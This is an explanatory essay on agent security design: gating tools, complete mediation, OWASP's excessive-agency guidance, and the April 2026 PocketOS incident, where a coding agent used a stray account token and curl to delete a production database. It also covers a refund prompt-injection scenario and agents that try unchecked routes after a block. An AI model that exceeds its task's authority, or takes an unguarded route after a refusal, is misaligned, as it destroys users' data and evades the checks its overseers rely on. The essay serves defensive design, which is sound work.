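# Giving an AI agent only tools that pass through a safety check

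## What it means to leave a model only the checked path

An AI agent is a language model together with software that acts on the model's output, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or refunding a customer. If an action could do harm, developers require it to pass a check first. The design rule discussed here is that developers should never connect the model to a lower-level tool, interface or credential that would let it produce the same effect without the check.

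The rule predates language models by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out most of the rule for the US Air Force, whose staff had to share large computers but didn't all have the same clearance. The rule matters again because developers often give agents a command line or a web client, general tools that can do nearly everything the narrow ones do, and because text an agent reads can influence the actions it requests.

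### From text to action

A language model outputs text, and other software has to read that text and act on it before any money moves. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in its developer documentation for Claude, describes the steps. The developer's software sends the model the conversation and a list of *tools*, which are functions the model can ask the software to run. Each tool is listed with a name and a schema that specifies its arguments. If the model's reply contains a structured request for a tool, the software extracts the arguments, runs the function and sends the result back with the next input. This repeats until the model replies without a request. *Binding* a tool to a model means setting up the software to list the tool to the model and run the calls the model makes.

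The model receives a function's schema and result but not its code, so the function can use a password without exposing it to the model.

Many tools come from outside the developer's program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agent software uses to discover and call tools offered by other programs, with one message to request the list of tools and another to call one. Calls to some tools don't pass through the developer's code at all. For example, Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the run has usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of it. The developer can intervene mainly by deciding whether to enable such a tool.

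Anthropic also publishes ready-made schemas for a shell (a command line that runs any program on the machine), for file editing and for controlling a browser. It has trained Claude on these schemas and reports that the model calls them more reliably than custom tools for the same job. This is a sound engineering reason to give an agent a shell, despite the rule that it should have only tools that pass through a safety check.

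### One refund, three routes

A shop might let its support agent refund a customer up to 50 pounds. The developer writes a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. The tool refuses any amount above 50 pounds and otherwise sends the refund to the payment service, an outside company's server that accepts requests carrying the shop's secret payment key. The check on the amount is the *gate*, the component that allows or refuses a requested action before it takes effect.

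The agent has two more tools. One sends web requests, because customers ask where their parcels are and couriers publish tracking pages. The other is a shell, which the developer found handy for searching order files. The payment key sits in an environment variable, a named value that programs started from the agent's software inherit, and the web-request tool fills in such variables when a request mentions one. So there are three routes to the payment service:

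- model → `issue_refund` → limit check → payment service
- model → web-request tool, with the key → payment service
- model → shell → any program that can send a web request, with the key → payment service

A customer's message might include a line addressed to the agent, claiming that a manager has approved a refund of 400 pounds and that the refund tool is out of order. This is *prompt injection*, text placed in what a model reads that steers it into actions its user did not ask for. The limit check would block a refund of 400 pounds, but a web request sent straight to the payment service would bypass the check. This can also happen without an attacker, because an agent that is refused a refund of 80 pounds may try the next tool that looks as if it would finish the job.

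The web-request tool is a *raw capability*, meaning a tool, interface or credential that produces an effect without passing the check meant to govern that effect. If the developer removes it, the agent can still send the same request with the same key by running one shell command. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was a real case of this problem, in which there were two routes to the same action and only one had a check.

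Removing the shell as well would close the unchecked path. Several repairs that leave the shell in place might also close it, though each has a limitation. The key in the environment is *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program can use just because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without anyone granting it for the task. The developer can move the key into a *credential broker*, a service that holds keys and passwords and uses them on the agent's behalf without giving them to the agent. But if the broker attaches the key to any request bound for the payment service, the agent can still spend money with the key even though it can't steal it. The broker would then be a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the broker has to apply the 50-pound limit itself or accept requests only from `issue_refund`.

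Another repair is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. A sandbox that blocks the payment service's address stops the shell from contacting the service directly. But the refund function needs that address, so it and the shell must have different permissions, or the shell will be able to reach the address too.

Following *least privilege*, the rule that a component should have only the authority its current task needs, would mean using a narrower key. If the payment company offered keys that could only issue refunds of up to 50 pounds, the company would enforce the limit itself, whichever of the three routes a request took. Few developers control the services their agents call, so they usually have to work out what they can do in their own systems.

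### The path condition

The problem in the refund example can be stated generally with a graph. Its points are the model *M*, the gate *G*, the protected effect *E*, each tool, and each program a tool can start. An arrow runs from one point to another wherever the first can set off the second. The condition is that every path from *M* to *E* contains *G*, in which case graph theorists say that *G* dominates *E*. An equivalent test, which is easier to apply, is to delete *G* and see whether *M* can still reach *E*. In the shop, deleting the limit check leaves two paths. Removing the web-request tool as well leaves one, so the condition still fails.

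Security engineers call this property *complete mediation*, meaning that every access to a protected resource passes through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is the classic statement of the principle and calls it the main underpinning of a protection system. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes the same requirement among its obligations: "Every side-effecting route reaches the shared gate before execution."

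In a system with several gates, there may be no single gate that lies on every path, so the requirement is that every path contain at least one. The test is to delete all the gates at once and check that no path remains. A system can pass this test and still fail if its gates need to keep a shared count, such as how many times an approval has been used. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a company's report on its own design, describes an approval service that signs a short-lived pass for one exact request. A local gate compares the outgoing request with the pass and marks the pass as used before letting the request go. Wang points out that two regional gates with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same pass, so a single-use approval can be used twice even though every path has a gate.

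The shop has a simpler version of this problem. Eight calls to `issue_refund` at 50 pounds each all pass the gate, though they add up to 400 pounds. The path condition guarantees that every refund goes through the gate, but not that the gate applies the right rule. A developer who wants to limit the total has to write a gate that keeps track of it.

The drawing can also change while the agent runs. If the shell can edit the file that holds `issue_refund`, the model can change the 50 to 5,000 and then pass the check as usual. If the shell can save a script where a nightly job will run it, the model can add a path that isn't in the drawing. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same regress in file permissions. They wrote that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one must ask whether O'Hara has access to it, can change who has access, can change who may change that, and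 so on.

If a gate cannot finish its check, say because the order database does not answer, it can *fail closed* and refuse the action, or fail open and let it through. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design in which a table assigns each kind of side-effecting action to one named checkpoint, and the system denies any kind missing from the table. This gives an auditor something more specific to compare with the running system than a general promise of complete mediation. The paper also names operations that escape its checkpoints, including browser plugin state. Yu's *Metis* (2026) describes an agent runtime (the software between a model and its tools) that can fail open in a bypass mode chosen by the user. Some hard checks stay on in this mode, but if the classifier that judges the remaining calls breaks down, the call proceeds. Yu openly documents this as a consequence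 of the user's choice, but it means that an attacker who can crash the classifier can get past it.

### Unlisted, refused and out of reach

A developer who says that an agent "can't" issue a large refund may mean any of three things, and they give very different protection.

The software may leave an unchecked tool off the list it gives the model. The model then has no schema for the tool and will seldom ask for it. But if the code that runs calls accepts more tool names than the list shows, a model that picks up the tool's name from an email can still call it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may vary its list according to the permissions that come with a request, but it must implement proper access controls regardless. Yu also measured listing and running separately, in a test on a child agent, which is an agent that another agent starts with reduced authority. With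 both the permission gate and the filtered tool list in place, the runtime blocked a forbidden effect and hid all five tools that the child might have used to escape its restrictions. With both protections off, the effect went through and the tools were visible. The test covered declared cases on Yu's own system, so it shows that the mechanism works in those cases but is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

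Alternatively, the software can list the tool but refuse the call. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call, and the agent carries on from there. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a test condition in which a guard called AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent later reached the outcome the user had authorized. The guard also blocked nine legitimate proposals, and none of those runs reached the authorized outcome. The numbers are small, but they support the paper's remark that "A block is a state transition, not the final outcome". The paper also notes that after a block an agent may turn to another privileged path, which in the shop is the shell.

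An effect may also be out of reach because no path leads to it. Once the unchecked routes are removed, no sequence of calls the model can write will produce a single refund of 400 pounds, and we can know this without predicting how the model will behave. This guarantee depends on the whole arrangement rather than on any single tool. It also covers only the effect we chose to prevent, so the model can still issue a 30-pound refund to someone who never bought anything.

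### Four places to put the safety

The simplest measure is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "never refund more than 50 pounds". It relies on the model following that sentence in every context. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that even training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs. In their illustration, a monitor that correctly denies access 99 percent of the time leaves 1 percent of cases that attackers can search for and exploit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reaches a similar view by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation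 to enforce. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's author as saying that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Instructions are still useful because they cover situations for which nobody wrote a check, and Christodorescu and colleagues call hardening a component valuable but rarely sufficient on its own.

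Detection after the act means letting the refund go out and finding it in the records later. This depends on the records being complete, the agent being unable to alter them, somebody reading them in time, and the damage being reversible. The shop might recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall an email. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this approach as "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They thought the comparison fit computers poorly, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces.

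The shop as first described checks refunds at call time but leaves the raw route open. Even a flawless check relies on the model choosing the tool that has it. For any refund made through another tool, this arrangement protects no better than the sentence in the instructions. It is the easiest of the four arrangements to overrate, since a test of `issue_refund` will pass every time. Yu, discussing a study of a coding agent's permission gate, observes that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, and concludes that a gate must report which paths it actually covers.

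Adding a check to the shell that refuses any command mentioning the payment service can still miss some payments. The check has to judge what a program will do from its text, and a program can assemble the address from pieces when it runs. More generally, Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agent systems lack the layers at which operating systems traditionally enforce policy, so enforcement at the final tool call can leave gaps. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, and rules at too high a level may not correspond to anything the system can enforce.

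The case for removing the raw route is strong: protection no longer depends on the model preferring the checked route. It still depends on the developer having found every raw route, on the gate being correct and hard to tamper with, and on nobody later giving the agent a new general-purpose tool. Removing a raw route such as a shell also removes useful functions. And the right amount of authority may be hard to know in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project and then asks it to summarise the issue. Only the first task needs write access to a comment box, and the developer could not have known what the user would ask for.

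### Where the ideas come from

In 1972, the Air Force worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. It had to meet three requirements: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to analyze and test completely. The path condition is the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The edited refund file violates the requirement that nobody can tamper with it.

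Anderson's panel illustrated the failure with a computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

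The same report contains a rule very close to the one for agents. Anderson wrote that a system that only answers database queries could be secure even on ordinary hardware, provided that it checks every reference to the data and that users have only the query facilities and cannot use them for general programming. A hidden trap door in the underlying software would still be a risk. A shell allows general programming, so giving one to a support agent removes the condition that made the query system defensible.

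Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Besides complete mediation and least privilege, they asked for *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone legitimate, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets someone in, and nobody notices. They also described the *protected subsystem*, a set of programs that alone can access some data directly and that other programs can call only at fixed entry points. `issue_refund` is meant to be such an entry point, but it isn't one while the key is available outside it. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble that the designer should look into.

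The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own licence, but it had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. A UT Austin lecture, *Confused Deputy*, attributes the fault to too much ambient authority.

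Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Most agent tools work with names, the arrangement Hardy was trying to avoid. The Model Context Protocol guidance discusses the identifiers that tools return, such as a shopping basket's number. For servers that authenticate their callers, it says "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

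Object-capability systems, which go back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, build on the same idea. A program can affect an object only if it holds a reference to that object, and nobody can forge a reference. A programmer can therefore hand over a restricted object in place of the full one. The shop would keep the full payment client, which can refund any amount, and give the agent's side a small object whose only operation is a refund of up to 50 pounds. The small object holds the reference to the client and passes on the requests it allows. This protects the money only if references are the sole way to reach it. That condition fails in several popular programming languages, which let any code import the modules for files and networks, and it fails if the agent has a shell with the payment key in its environment.

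## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026: one action, two routes, one check

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database, the live one its customers relied on, with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted the database.

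Most of the evidence comes from two people on opposite sides of the dispute. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while his company was still missing three months of records. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after Railway had recovered the records.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

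The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, Railway's name for the disk that keeps a service's data. It needed an API token to do this, a secret string that a program sends to prove whose account it is using. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove custom web domains.

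The agent then used `curl`, a command-line program for sending web requests, to call the `volumeDelete` operation on Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The request included the token and the identifier of one volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Both men's accounts give the same command, and Abdelwahab confirms that Railway's server accepted it as an ordinary authenticated request.

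Why the agent made the call is less certain. When Crane asked, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is generated text rather than a log of what produced the call, so calling it a "confession" gives it too much weight. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule's narrow wording also supports this, because whoever writes such a rule has to think of the dangerous action beforehand.

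Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and he had restored a three-month-old backup. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery appeared complete and that the outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

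### Two routes to the same deletion

A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately.

Abdelwahab had described the dashboard route in an earlier engineering post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The server first confirms that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change it also requires the user to be an administrator and to complete two-factor authentication, if they have set it up. It then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels within 48 hours, the server restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on disk. The two routes looked like this:

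- person → dashboard → permission checks → 48-hour wait → permanent deletion
- agent → `curl` with the token → API → permanent deletion

The wait gives a person the chance to stop the deletion, which goes ahead if nobody reacts. It isn't strictly a gate, because the server doesn't refuse anything. But it was the main protection against a mistake by someone who had permission. The API route lacked it, so the API and the token together were a raw capability.

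The code in the engineering post has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. The function that starts a deletion waits only if the caller has requested a delay and supplied both a user and a record of the change. If any of these is missing, it deletes the volume immediately. A function that failed closed would refuse the request or wait anyway. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether `volumeDelete` used this function. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says only that the API call ran an operation with no grace period.

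Railway's staff already knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix the conflict by calling `volumeDelete` but picked the volume with the production data. In the resulting thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the data was gone and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard: "The GraphQL API bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." (GraphQL is the query language the API uses.) The customer blamed their own error and mentioned no agent, so the missing safeguard was dangerous to people too.

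Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed volume deletion among its ordinary examples, with a warning that it was permanent, although Abdelwahab calls the operation a "legacy endpoint". API tokens could skip another safeguard too. In January, Railway (2026) had let administrators require two-factor authentication from every member of a workspace, a team's shared area, but the same notice said that API tokens would keep working as before.

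### What the token could do, and what happened to the backups

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far a customer could have restricted the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- An account token reaches everything in every workspace the user belongs to.
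- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and the customer can confine it to one environment.
- OAuth, a standard way to let an outside application act for a user, gives the application only the permissions that the user approves.

The token in the file was an account token, the broadest of the four types. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

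Each man is partly right. Railway's *Public API* distinguishes account, workspace and project tokens by where they work, not by what they can do there. So Crane could have limited a token to one environment, but he couldn't have used the token page to create one that could only manage domains.

They also differ about the backups. Crane wrote that one call removed both the data and the backups because Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab says that the call set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records attached to it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Some copy clearly survived, but he doesn't say which one the engineers used. Railway's *Backups* still includes the line Crane quoted, that wiping a volume deletes all its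 backups. Crane was wrong to fear that the data was lost for good, but he couldn't recover it himself, and a backup that only the hosting company can find is of limited use to a customer during an outage.

### Four changes that might have helped

Keeping the token off the machine would have prevented the deletion, provided that the agent could reach no other credential. Railway also offers a command-line program with its own command for deleting a volume. If someone had logged in to that program on the same machine, an agent with a shell could have run the command. Neither account settles whether anyone had. Moving the token into a credential broker would have helped only if the broker blocked deletions.

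In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with the least privilege it needs. This is sound advice, but the agent used a credential that belonged to its user, so PocketOS would also have had to keep the agent from reading the file containing that credential.

A narrower token might have prevented the call, depending on its scope. A workspace token would have made no difference if staging and production shared a workspace. A project token for staging should have stopped the call, because Railway's server accepts such a token only for requests to that environment. But the request named a volume and no environment, so if staging and production shared the volume, the result would have depended on how the server handled shared resources. A project token for production would have allowed the deletion, and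 Crane would have needed one if the domains belonged to the live service. Only a token limited to domain operations was certain to block the call. Guidance on tool scope favours such narrow permissions, but Railway's token page did not offer this one.

A confirmation step that the agent could answer itself would have been weak protection. Railway now ships a local MCP server, a program on the customer's own machine, that handles destructive tools this way. According to Railway, the server returns a preview and then requires the argument `confirm: true`, which the model can supply. If the agent really had mistaken the volume for a staging volume, a preview showing that it was in production might have prevented the call, but only if the model took the preview into account. The preview would not have made the loss reversible.

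Crane asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message or email. That would have blocked the call until a person approved it, and Crane, who hadn't asked for any deletion, would presumably have refused. It would have been less help to the customer of 13 April, who meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one.

If both routes had delayed deletion, the agent would still have sent the same request, and the database would probably have gone offline. In the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's support bot describes a volume awaiting deletion as effectively frozen. But Crane noticed the loss within minutes. He could have cancelled the deletion with the link Railway emails to administrators, so PocketOS would have had a short outage instead of a weekend without its records.

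Railway chose this repair. Its *Changelog #0288* announces that the API now holds volume deletions for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab says the company also delays deleting the backups and will reconsider how its token page presents the choices.

### Undo as an alternative to removal

Abdelwahab's policy is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast, and to put the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. For a hosting company, this has advantages over removing the dangerous tool. Railway changed one operation on its own servers, and the change covered every script and agent that might call it, including any using a stray token. Customers didn't have to search their disks for old credentials first. Agents can still delete volumes, which they need to do when they clean up test systems. The server also doesn't need to check whether a request is sensible,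 because a person has two days to decide that.

An agent's speed is another argument for a delay. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

Both routes from the agent to permanent loss of a volume now include the wait. Railway has therefore met the path condition for permanent loss, with the customer's administrators acting as the gate. It has not met the condition for the lesser effect of taking a volume offline, which the agent can still do with one call. A business can suffer badly from an outage even if it later recovers every record, as the rental firms did that Saturday.

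The undo also works only if someone notices the deletion in time. Railway relies on an email to alert the administrators, and a deletion on a Friday evening becomes final on Sunday evening. According to a later user report, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a volume attached to no service doesn't appear in the dashboard, so a customer can't see or cancel its pending deletion there.

An agent can also destroy data without deleting a volume. Railway's command-line program lets a user delete individual files inside one. The changelog that announced the delay also introduced standard SSH connections, a common way to run commands on a remote machine. An agent with a suitable key could use one to delete files from a running service. The announced delay covers deletions of whole volumes, and nothing in the announcement extends it to the files inside them. Backups can help recover lost data, but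 not always all of it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

Some actions cannot be undone. Once a payment has reached a stranger's account or an email has been read, the sender depends on the recipient's goodwill. A developer can hold payments and messages in a queue for an hour so that they can be stopped before they go out, but this works only if the agent has no other way to send them. Leaks are harder to guard against, because the harm occurs when the data is read, and delaying access would make the data useless for legitimate work. The same limit applied to the PocketOS token. A Railway account token can perform any API action its owner can, including managing environment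 variables, where developers often keep passwords. If the agent had copied those passwords to an outside address, no 48-hour window would have brought them back, and PocketOS would have had to replace them.

### Railway's claim about a fixed set of tools

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's remote MCP server, which Railway had launched a week before the deletion, instead of the raw API. He argues that Railway has fixed the server's tools in advance, so it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue".

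This has some merit. De Arkland lists the server's seven launch tools in *Better Rails for Agents*. Four identify the user, list projects or services, and create a project. Another redeploys a service, and none deletes a volume directly. An agent with these tools but no shell or token could not have sent the request that PocketOS's agent sent. Crane warned customers that the server used the same authorization model that had let the agent delete his data. His warning was too harsh, since customers who connect through OAuth choose which projects the agent can access and get short-lived tokens.

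The remaining two tools weaken the claim. One, `railway-agent`, takes a request in ordinary language and passes it to Railway's own AI agent, which has a larger set of internal tools. Railway (2026) called this tool the "natural-language escape hatch". De Arkland says the command-line version can do anything the user can do and nothing more. So a fixed list of tool names allows a much longer list of possible effects, and a second model interprets the request.

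Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages every destructive change for the user to review. But the same outside agent can also call the other tool, `accept-deploy`, which commits staged changes. An agent could therefore request a deletion with one tool and approve it with the other. A label marking `accept-deploy` as destructive should prevent this, because Railway says that clients that respect such labels will prompt the user. The check therefore runs in the customer's editor rather than on Railway's server, and it fails if the editor ignores the label or the user has turned off prompts. A volume deleted this way should still get the 48-hour wait.

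A fixed set of tools can also grow. Railway's current documentation lists about sixty tools for the remote server, including ones that delete a backup, reset a database password and hand work to other agents in the cloud. The local server has a tool named `remove_volume`. Each addition may be reasonable by itself, but a customer who judged the server safe when it had seven tools would have to judge it again.

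The claim also covers only calls that go through the server, which the agent at PocketOS didn't use. Connecting an agent to seven safe tools doesn't take away anything it can already reach through its shell. Abdelwahab praises the server for needing no tokens on disk, but Railway has since changed the default connection to one that reuses the customer's login to the command-line program. That keeps the credential out of the editor's settings, but the login remains on the machine, where an agent with a shell could use it to run the command that deletes a volume. Railway advises customers to limit the MCP server to non-critical environments where possible.

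## The OWASP rule on excessive agency: how narrow a tool should be

A developer who gives an agent a short list of tools still has to decide how much each tool can do. The best-known guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its list for applications built on language models includes an entry called *excessive agency*.

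OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whatever the cause of the bad output, whether an attacker planted instructions in an email or the model made a mistake, as the PocketOS agent apparently did.

OWASP traces the problem to three faults, which often occur together. *Excessive functionality* means that the agent has functions its job doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might install an extension that can also change and delete them, or might leave a tool connected after trying it out and choosing a better one. *Excessive permissions* means that the account a tool uses on another system allows more than the tool needs. A tool meant only to read a database might log in with an account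 that can also insert, update and delete records. *Excessive autonomy* means that the application carries out high-impact actions without an independent check, for example by deleting a user's documents without asking first.

The PocketOS agent had excessive permissions through its account token, and excessive autonomy because nobody had to approve the deletion. It is harder to say whether it had excessive functionality, because it sent the request from a command line, which coding agents use for much of their ordinary work.

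### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency was eighth in an early version of OWASP's list and sixth in the 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and the entry is now third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The three causes are the same, and OWASP still advises developers to minimize the tools an agent has, what those tools can do and what permissions they hold.

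Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the new ranking, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The rest came from 6,639 incidents, which OWASP's classifiers had sorted from 7,714 in public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that votes and incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

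This is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, although incident counts can be misleading. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to security teams working hard to stop it. The ranking also doesn't show how well the remedies work, since it doesn't compare agents with narrow tools to agents with broad ones.

OWASP has a separate list for agents. The security company Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* recommends it once a model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The list also covers the misuse of legitimate tools. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing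 agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. If that agent has to email invoices, the developer must keep its email tool but limit what it can send and to whom.

### The mailbox assistant

OWASP's main example is a personal assistant that summarizes incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer chose an extension that can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions. When the assistant summarizes the message, the instructions lead it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the user's password because the assistant acts as a confused deputy, using its access to the mailbox on the attacker's behalf.

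The assistant can't do its job without reading private mail, some of it from strangers. OWASP's remedies therefore all deal with sending.

One remedy is for the developer to replace the extension with one that can only read mail, so the model has no function for sending it. But the login behind the tool may still allow sending, and an agent with shell access that finds the login can use it to contact the mail server directly.

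A read-only credential prevents that. The assistant connects to the mail service through OAuth, using a credential whose *scope*, a label for what it permits, covers only reading. The mail service then refuses to send anything with that credential, whichever program makes the request. Even if the developer left the send function connected by mistake, the model would only get an error when it called the function. This is better protection than the read-only tool alone, because the developer doesn't have to find every program that could use the credential. However, it doesn't restrict any other mail login stored on the same machine.

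The remaining remedy is to have the user review each draft and press send. This suits an assistant that is supposed to write replies, since the other two remedies would remove a feature the user wants. The agent must not be able to send the message itself, so its tools should only save drafts, and a separate program should send each one after the user clicks. Railway's `confirm: true` argument would not meet this standard. The user also has to read each draft carefully, because a helpful reply to a colleague that includes a paragraph from someone else's private email is harder to spot than a message to an unknown address.

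Information can also leave the mailbox without an email being sent. If the assistant can fetch web pages, the model can put private text into a web address on the attacker's server and request it, and the server will record the text. The program that displays the summary could leak data in the same way if it automatically fetches links, a risk that ReversingLabs mentions among the additions to the 2026 list. OWASP advises developers not to give an application a tool for fetching web addresses if it doesn't need one. Even if no data can leave, an injected message could still make the summary false.

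OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, but classes this as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it. The limit made more sense for an earlier version of the example, in OWASP's *LLM08*, where the attacker's email made the assistant send spam from the user's mailbox. Ten messages an hour is too few for a spam campaign, but an attacker who wants a confidential document needs only one.

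### Five levels of access to a database

In another OWASP example, an agent recommends products to customers. It needs to read the database's `products` table, so its database account should have read-only access to that table and no access to others. This works well for a catalogue, which every customer may see. The shop's support agent is harder to restrict, because each order belongs to a particular customer. A read-only account for the `orders` table would stop the agent from changing orders but still let it read every customer's orders.

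Suppose the support agent starts with a tool, `run_query`, that runs any command in SQL, the usual language for reading and changing databases. The developer can apply least privilege at five levels: the tool inventory, the invocation, the argument, the returned data and delegation.

The tool inventory is the set of tools connected to the agent. Here the developer would replace `run_query` with `get_order`, whose code contains one fixed query, so the model supplies an order number instead of SQL. The agent can then no longer update or delete data or access any other table, provided it has no other route to the database.

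The list of tools can grow again later, as it did on Railway's remote server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls this "tool-set drift". It also counts changes to an outside tool server's descriptions as drift, and recommends a new approval whenever the tools change.

At the invocation level, the software decides whether a particular call may go ahead. For example, the shop could refuse `get_order` until a customer has signed in. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that the system must still check whose authority the call would use and whether that authority covers the call. A developer can also choose the tools again at each step, as in the RiskGate experiment.

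A customer who has signed in might still ask for a neighbour's order. To prevent this, the developer has to check the argument, and the simplest way is to build the check into the query:

`SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The question marks are placeholders that the database fills with values, which it never runs as commands. The model supplies the order number, but the software takes the customer's identifier from the signed-in session, so the model can't change it. If the model supplied both, an attacker who knew a neighbour's order number and customer identifier could get the agent to use them. Progent, a research system, applies policies to the arguments of tool calls. In the shop, such a policy could allow refunds only for the current customer's orders.

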